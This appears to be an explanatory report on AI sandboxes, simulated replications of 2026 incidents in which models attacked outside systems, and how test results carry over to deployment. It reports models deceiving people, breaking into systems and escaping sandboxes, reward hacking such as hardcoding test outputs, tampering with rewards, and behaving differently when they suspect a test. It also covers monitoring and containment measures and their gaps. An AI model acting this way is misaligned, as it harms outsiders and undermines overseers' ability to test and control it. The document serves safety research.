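Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents to compare models under similar conditions. The assigned task had no permitted solution, and the internet was a realistic simulation. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, 82% of the time, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

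The improvement over Mythos 5 is large, but newer models were not always better. The rate for Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, was 22%, lower than for either of its successors. The rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

A deeper problem is that the replication can't show whether a model would stop on the real internet. In every harmful run, the model had stated that the whole environment was simulated or that the people in it were bots or actors, and it was right. One model might say this because it has noticed a flaw in the simulation, and would stop on the real internet. Another might say it whenever the task requires an attack, even on the real internet. The two would behave the same way in the replication, like the hospital AIs that agree in training and differ once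 a second drug is added.

A transport formula makes the missing quantity visible. If a model acts harmfully only after saying that its surroundings are simulated, then

```
P*(harm) = P(harm | says simulated) × P*(says simulated)
```

Suppose a model says "simulated" in 60% of the replication's runs and acts harmfully in half of those, or 30% of all runs. If it said "simulated" in only 5% of runs on the real internet, and still acted harmfully in half of those, the rate there would be 2.5%. If it said so in 60% of runs, the rate would still be 30%. The replication can estimate how often the model acts harmfully when it says "simulated", provided that saying so leads to the same behaviour in both places, but it can't estimate how often the model would say so on the real internet.

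Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it is in one. That is sensible, since the incidents show that models also say they are in a simulation when they are not. But this does not justify reading 31% as the rate at which Opus 5 would harm real people.

Suspicion can also make a model look better than it is. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may go ahead with an attack, but one that thinks its behaviour is being tested tends to hold back. AISI saw no attacks from Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, when it reran the July incident, and thinks this may be partly because the model more often suspected a test of its alignment. AISI left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the comparison because it recognised simulations too often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic credits better training for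 some of the improvement in newer models, but AISI can't rule out that they were cautious because they recognised the test. In a separate set of 100 simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues also found that newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test more often than older ones.

### What a handful of cases can show

Since July, developers have known from a single case at Anthropic that at least some capable models, in some exercises, can't be relied on to notice the real internet and stop. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar problem with OpenAI's models, which broke into a real website that shared a fictional company's name after they were mistakenly given internet access in another Irregular exercise. Because Irregular was involved in both cases, they are not fully independent evidence about models.

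These cases are not enough to estimate how often models make this mistake. The three incidents from July involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about 0.004%. That figure is a poor measure of the models' behavior, because nobody has reported how many of the other runs reached the real internet and gave the model a reason to leave its assigned target. AISI's figures are more informative because every run had internet access. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate in that test could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. Some of AISI's exercises also had faulty instructions that ruled out the intended solution, so the rate could be much lower in exercises without such faults.

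The cases also can't be used to rank the models, because each model faced a different exercise. In July, Anthropic noted that only its most recent model had stopped on its own, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. The reruns showed that the stop was probably luck. When Anthropic later started several models from the same points in the transcripts, their ranking depended on the transcript. Opus 5 declined to take the next step in all reruns from the Mythos 5 case but in almost none from the research model's case.

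METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents but had published no findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate assessment written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's August risk report. For the new investigation, METR can also examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which could show how often a model reached the real internet, recognised it and left other people's systems alone.

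## Sandboxes as containment and as training grounds

Closing the internet connection would have protected the companies that language models attacked in the 2026 incidents, but it would not have changed what the models knew or how they tended to behave. A model keeps both its knowledge and its tendencies when its developer releases it. Developers also build sandboxes to teach models something useful. Whether one sandbox can serve for both containment and training depends on what it has to contain.

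Containing actions means nothing the agent does inside the sandbox has any effect outside it. Containing information means the agent can't find out about the outside, for example that it is running on a computer or that someone is testing it. Containing knowledge means the agent doesn't leave with causal knowledge it could use for a harmful plan.

A sandbox can contain an agent's actions without containing what the agent learns. For example, an agent might learn to run a simulated shop on a computer with no network connection. Its actions can't reach real customers, and if the simulated town is invented, the agent may not know that the real shop exists. After training, the developer copies the agent to the real shop's computer. If the simulated customers responded to prices as real ones do, the agent can now use what it learned to influence real customers. Cutting the network doesn't prevent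 this, because the developer transfers the agent deliberately.

### Teaching a mechanism and withholding it

Experience in the source can justify a plan in the target only if the two share every mechanism the plan relies on, except those the agent can learn by observing the target. To keep an agent from planning something harmful, the developer has to change or leave out at least one mechanism that the harmful plan relies on and that the agent can't learn by observing the target. If a useful plan and a harmful one rely on exactly the same mechanisms, no single sandbox can teach an agent the useful plan without also teaching it the harmful one.

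An agent has to know how harm happens to avoid causing it by accident. Suppose a drug starts to work at 10 milligrams and becomes dangerous at 40. An agent that trains on accurate simulated patients learns to stay between these limits, so it also learns what dose would injure someone. A developer could hide the dangerous dose by making the simulated patients tolerate up to 400 milligrams, but the agent might then prescribe 100 milligrams to a real patient.

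An agent with a narrow enough job doesn't need to know the mechanism. If all patients are alike, the rule "give 20 milligrams" works and contains no information about which doses are dangerous. But it may fail for a patient whose body clears the drug slowly. The theorems on adaptable agents imply that an agent that chooses well under a wide range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects its goal. The conflict therefore grows as agents become more adaptable. The theorems don't cover variables that don't affect the goal, and an agent can remain ignorant of those.

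A simulator can also rank plans correctly while being wrong about the size of their effects, as when the shop simulator underestimated sales equally at both prices. A developer could use such a simulator to teach which plan is better without revealing the true numbers. This helps only if the harmful plan needs exact numbers and the useful one does not.

Another option is to keep the agent in the sandbox and take out only its plans. People could ask it for a delivery timetable, for example, then check the timetable and carry it out themselves. Most of the agent's knowledge would stay there, but somebody would have to understand each plan well enough to check it. This also doesn't suit work such as serving customers, where the agent has to respond at every step.

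### Accuracy only where the wanted plans need it

The conflict arises separately for each mechanism, so a developer can make a simulator accurate in some places and wrong in others. Suppose the shop's owner wants the agent to set prices, but not to drive the rival shop out of business by selling below cost. Setting prices well and driving out the rival both depend on how customers respond to prices, but only driving out the rival also depends on how long it can survive without customers. The developer can therefore simulate customers accurately and give the simulated rival unlimited money.

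Suppose selling below cost loses 200 a week, the real rival would close after ten weeks, and having no rival would be worth 5,000. The plan would gain 3,000 in reality. In a simulator where the rival never closes, it only loses 200 a week, so an agent that learns only there has no reason to adopt it. This works only if the simulator makes the plan look less profitable than it is. If the simulated rival closed after two weeks, the agent would learn that the plan is even more profitable than it really is.

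More generally, let U be the set of mechanisms the wanted plans rely on and D the set the harmful plan relies on. The developer can withhold the harmful plan without impairing the wanted ones only if D contains a mechanism that U does not. In a selection diagram, the developer deliberately adds a selection node to that mechanism.

How often a simulator can leave out knowledge that would help someone cause harm depends on the job. A robot that stacks cups needs accurate friction and weights but no model of people, so its simulator can omit almost everything a plan to harm someone would require. At the other extreme, a program that looks for software flaws to repair them needs to know the same flaws as an attacker. Persuasion is nearly as difficult, because a health campaign and a fraud both depend on what people find convincing.

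An agent trained for a broad job can learn every mechanism a harmful plan needs, even if no single task teaches them all. Suppose there are 100 mechanisms, each useful task relies on 10 of them at random, and a harmful plan relies on 4. If the agent has to learn 5 tasks, the chance that they cover all 4 mechanisms is about 3%. For 20 tasks it is about 60%, and for 50 tasks about 98%. Real tasks don't draw their mechanisms at random, so the exact figures mean little, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant can clearly withhold much less than the developer of a cup-stacking robot.

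Withholding a mechanism also works only temporarily, because an agent in the real world can discover it by observing and experimenting. The delay may still be valuable. The agent would have to experiment where people could notice, but that offers protection only if someone is watching.

The separation can instead happen inside the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, July 2026) studies a way to confine knowledge that has both good and harmful uses to particular parts of a language model, which an operator can switch on or off. A hospital could use the model with its knowledge of drug doses switched on, while a homework helper used the same model with that part off. The developer would no longer need to make the training material inaccurate. But switching a part off removes its knowledge for every purpose, so the hospital still could not use this method to block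 the harmful uses without losing the good ones.

### Agents raised without knowledge of the outside

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes a simulation sandbox, or "simbox", that would contain actions, information and knowledge together. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", meaning that an agent adopts other agents' goals or increases their ability to achieve them. The agents would grow up in simulated worlds with little technology, or with magic in its place, and never learn that the worlds are simulated. Human judges would score the agents' conduct from outside and never show them the scores, so the agents couldn't learn to please the judges. In the most demanding tests, one agent would gain power over its whole world and then have to choose between keeping that power and giving up its own life to revive and empower everyone else.

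For most agents, little or nothing except a score would leave the simulation. Developers would use the scores to compare designs (the structure of an agent's network and the way it learns). They would then use the best design to train a new agent in the real world. Cannell would let a complete agent out only if the expected benefit justified the risk.

This plan avoids the conflict between training and containment by mostly giving up on training. An agent that grew up with magic hasn't learned how to run a shop, and whatever it did learn stays behind. The developer transports only a claim about designs, which in causal notation is

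```
P*(agent is altruistic | do(design))
```

The selection node points to the agent's upbringing, since the tested agents learned from simulated worlds and the final agent learns from real data. Cannell expects a good design to produce altruism under either upbringing. In discussions of the proposal, he has pointed out that the human genome has changed little in 2,000 years and that people care for one another about as well as they did then, despite new technology. This is some evidence for his view, but every generation in that comparison had human parents and human bodies, and very few people held absolute power. The history of those who did is not reassuring, so his test of what an agent does with total power is the most valuable part of the proposal.

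The test would need many runs. If 100 agents of one design all gave up their power, a developer could be 95% confident that the design fails less than about 3% of the time in such worlds, provided the agents were independent. But Cannell expects a large computing cluster could run hundreds of agents at once only if they shared most of what they had learned, and 100 such agents would provide much weaker evidence than 100 raised separately.

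Critics answer that an agent may behave in new ways once it leaves the sandbox. In a simulated world, an agent's mind may have no physical location, but outside the agent could discover that it runs on hardware it can affect. Some behaviour may also appear only in agents larger than the ones tested. One critic compared the proposal with training a self-driving car. A simple driving program treats the real road like the simulated one, while a more capable agent would learn what the simulator left out and might act very differently.

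Cannell replies that his main plan doesn't move trained agents into the real world, and that running the chosen design there mostly means running the same code. This avoids the problem of transferring agents' memories, but the design might still behave differently in the real world. The same code can produce a different agent when it learns from different data, and the final agent would be the first of its kind to learn about computers, the internet and its own developers.

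Another dispute is over how much extra computing the method requires. Cannell estimates that it could require as little as one extra training run, because developers already make many exploratory runs and could make them in simulation. With 20 exploratory runs, one more would add 5% to the computing required. The estimate assumes that simulating a world takes little computing power compared with running the agents in it. Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022) calls the proposal very interesting and potentially important. In the discussion around that review, however, one worry was that developers would not get enough computing power for a rich enough world. Another was that the realism needed to judge an agent's values makes it harder to be sure the agent can't get out, which is another form of the conflict between training and containment.

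A capable agent might also infer that a world exists outside its simulation. Cannell thinks this is unlikely if the agent lacks the concepts of a computer or a simulation, and he compares it to a genius born in a village in 400 BCE, who had no realistic chance of discovering modern science. The argument is plausible for an agent that learns only from its simulated world. Religious belief could still spoil the test, because agents who believed in a god that rewards good conduct after death would have a selfish reason to behave well. Cannell therefore wants the designers to control the religions in their worlds too.

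### Models that have already read about the outside

Cannell excludes agents that have absorbed much of the internet, because they might be hard to contain and their awareness of the simulation could spoil the test. Today's leading language models are such agents, having read about computers, simulations, safety tests and quite possibly Cannell's proposal. Developers can hide particular facts from them, such as whether a given customer is real, but not the fact that a world exists outside the sandbox.

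Two parts of the proposal still work. Blocking network access contains a model's actions regardless of what it has read, as long as the block holds. Developers can also compare training methods by training copies of one model differently and giving them the same tests. One of Cannell's critics suggested giving simulated people invented preferences and seeing whether the agent learns them, which doesn't require a realistic world. The preferences would be useless outside the simulation, but the test would show whether the learning method works. However, an agent that knows the people are invented may treat them differently, so the test is better evidence that the method can learn preferences than that the agent will respect them.

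### Habits that leave with the model

Agents also learn habits in a sandbox, and these can persist in situations where the mechanism differs and the agent's causal knowledge is no longer correct. A habit is part of the agent's policy, so a new situation only has to look familiar enough to trigger it.

The best-studied harmful habit is reward hacking, which means getting a reward in training without completing the task. For example, if a model has to write a sorting program and the automatic test uses only three lists, it can earn the full reward by writing down the three sorted lists instead of a program. In a company, the same action causes a fault in the software. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September 2026 review by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, reports that modern agents often cheat on tests and sometimes ignore instructions not to. It cites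 a benchmark in which 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit written rationale.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used reinforcement learning to train models in four games that each had a flaw, such as a score that measured the wrong thing or a reward that the model could tamper with. The models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to.

The habit can also spread beyond the tasks where the model learned it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview in February. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, and the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. It also added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. In April it froze changes to its training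 environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings.

Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that it knew models could cheat in, to find out what such flaws could cause. It then tested the model in simulations where another language model generated the result of every action. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated companies, tampered with its own reward and gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. The model had behaved far less badly in the cybersecurity simulations before this training, so the flawed environments are the likely cause.

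The clearest numbers come from a later Anthropic simulation based on a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The task had no honest solution, and Anthropic made the attack technically easy so that the result would depend more on willingness than on skill. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack, and it attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs. Eight production models with ordinary training never did.

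The error bar on the 38% extends from about 26% to 52%, which is what about 50 runs would give. If each production model also had 50 runs, a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Even so, the difference is much too large to be chance.

The experiment shows that flawed training environments can produce this behaviour, but not how many flaws it takes. All 80 environments were flawed, compared with more than a tenth of the production mix before Anthropic repaired it. Anthropic hypothesises that the remaining flaws contributed to its own incidents. The effect may also vary between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes tests with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of cheating. EleutherAI found it harder than expected to get models to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning. When it trained them on examples instead, the GPT-OSS family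 carried cheating over to other coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 family did.

Better sandboxes may not be enough to prevent a model from learning to cheat, because the text it trains on can also affect how often it cheats. Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments on this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained a model on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat but contained no examples of cheating. The model then cheated either more often or less often, depending on the documents.

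### Predicting conduct after release from conduct in a test

A developer who tests a model in a sandbox and then releases it has a transport problem of its own. The source is the test, the target is deployment, and the developer wants to know how the model will behave there. One mechanism is certain to be the same in both, namely the model's policy, because the same network runs in both places. If s stands for the situation as the model sees it, then

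```
P*(harm) = Σ_s P(harm|s) × P*(s)
```

The test measures how often the model acts harmfully in each kind of situation, and records of real use show how common each kind is. The formula works only if the test covers every kind of situation that matters and s includes everything the model reacts to, which may include signs that it is being tested.

Suppose 1% of real tasks are impossible to complete as instructed, and that a model oversteps its limits in 20% of those and never otherwise. It will overstep in 0.2% of all tasks, or 2,000 times in a million. A test made up entirely of solvable tasks would find no cases, however long it ran. Anthropic had a similar gap before the incidents, because it had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

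Conduct doesn't carry over reliably even from one simulated test to another. Anthropic gave its models three tests after the incidents: the simulated hacking exercise already described, ordinary software jobs that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, and the Hugging Face simulation. The table shows how often four of the models failed each one:

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in a software job | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
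|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who ran only the Hugging Face simulation would have judged all four models equally safe. With only the software jobs, the developer would have ranked Mythos 5 as safer than Sonnet 4.6 and found nothing wrong with Mythos 5.1. The tests create openings for different kinds of misbehavior, so a low rate in one is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another, and presumably in deployment.

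Tests can also miss a difference that later proves important. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic compared it with a version that had trained on the early exercises about respecting limits. Mythos 5, which had not trained on them, did slightly worse, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found Mythos 5 more usable. The tests had too few situations where the exercises would have made a clear difference.

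One remedy is to test models on the mix of situations found in deployment. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations, with private details protected, and lets a new model answer them. OpenAI reports that the method improved its risk estimates for several GPT-5 models and exposed one form of cheating before release. It also made models less likely to recognise that they were in a test.

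However, the past conversations were with an older model. People may ask a more capable model for things they never asked before, and they will respond differently to its answers. For agents that use software, OpenAI simulates the tools' responses, and a wrong mechanism can distort the results, as in any simulator.

OpenAI has also replayed cases from its internal use in which a model had taken unwanted actions, this time with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. This is good evidence about past failures but weaker evidence about new ones, because OpenAI chose the cases from failures it knew about.

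### The laboratories' rules in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their sandboxes after the summer's incidents. OpenAI's main change is that it now trains its most capable models without live internet access, as Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the rules in full. If OpenAI's monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt the output of any research job within 35 seconds of an order.

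The ban on live internet access is a strong way to contain models' actions and keeps them from looking up new information about the outside world. It doesn't affect what they learned from text, and a trained model keeps its causal knowledge and habits when OpenAI releases it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now also monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

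OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated in August that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. At that time, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. For likely breaches of a critical security boundary, staff then had up to another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity. The 35 seconds in the November rules begin only when someone gives the order, so the time needed to notice a problem may matter much more. The automatic stop avoids that delay for contact with the internet.

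OpenAI also began to require more evidence of good behaviour during training, before a model reaches users. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should write a structured safety document before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The goal is a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that matching their rigour will be hard. A safety case for a model would have to explain why the model's behaviour in tests should carry over to deployment, which means listing the differences between the two.

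Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep the sandbox offline by default, to verify this before each test and to confirm that the task has a solution. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone connects the sandbox to the internet by mistake, the claim becomes false, and a model that discovers this may doubt everything else it was told. The instruction still applies, and the model can follow it without knowing which environment it is in.

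If a model loses reward during training only when a monitor detects a violation, it may learn to avoid detection and continue to do so in deployment. Anthropic therefore modified the training version of its monitor to avoid creating this incentive.

A model trained offline has to practise on copies of websites and services, so what it can learn depends more on how faithful the copies are. Awadallah and colleagues' replicas suggest that a model can lose little by learning to navigate websites this way, but nobody has shown the same for dealing with people. Offline training also gives a model more practice at correctly assuming that nothing around it is real. By enforcing limits in the sandbox as if people outside could get hurt, developers can keep this assumption from becoming an excuse for breaking rules.
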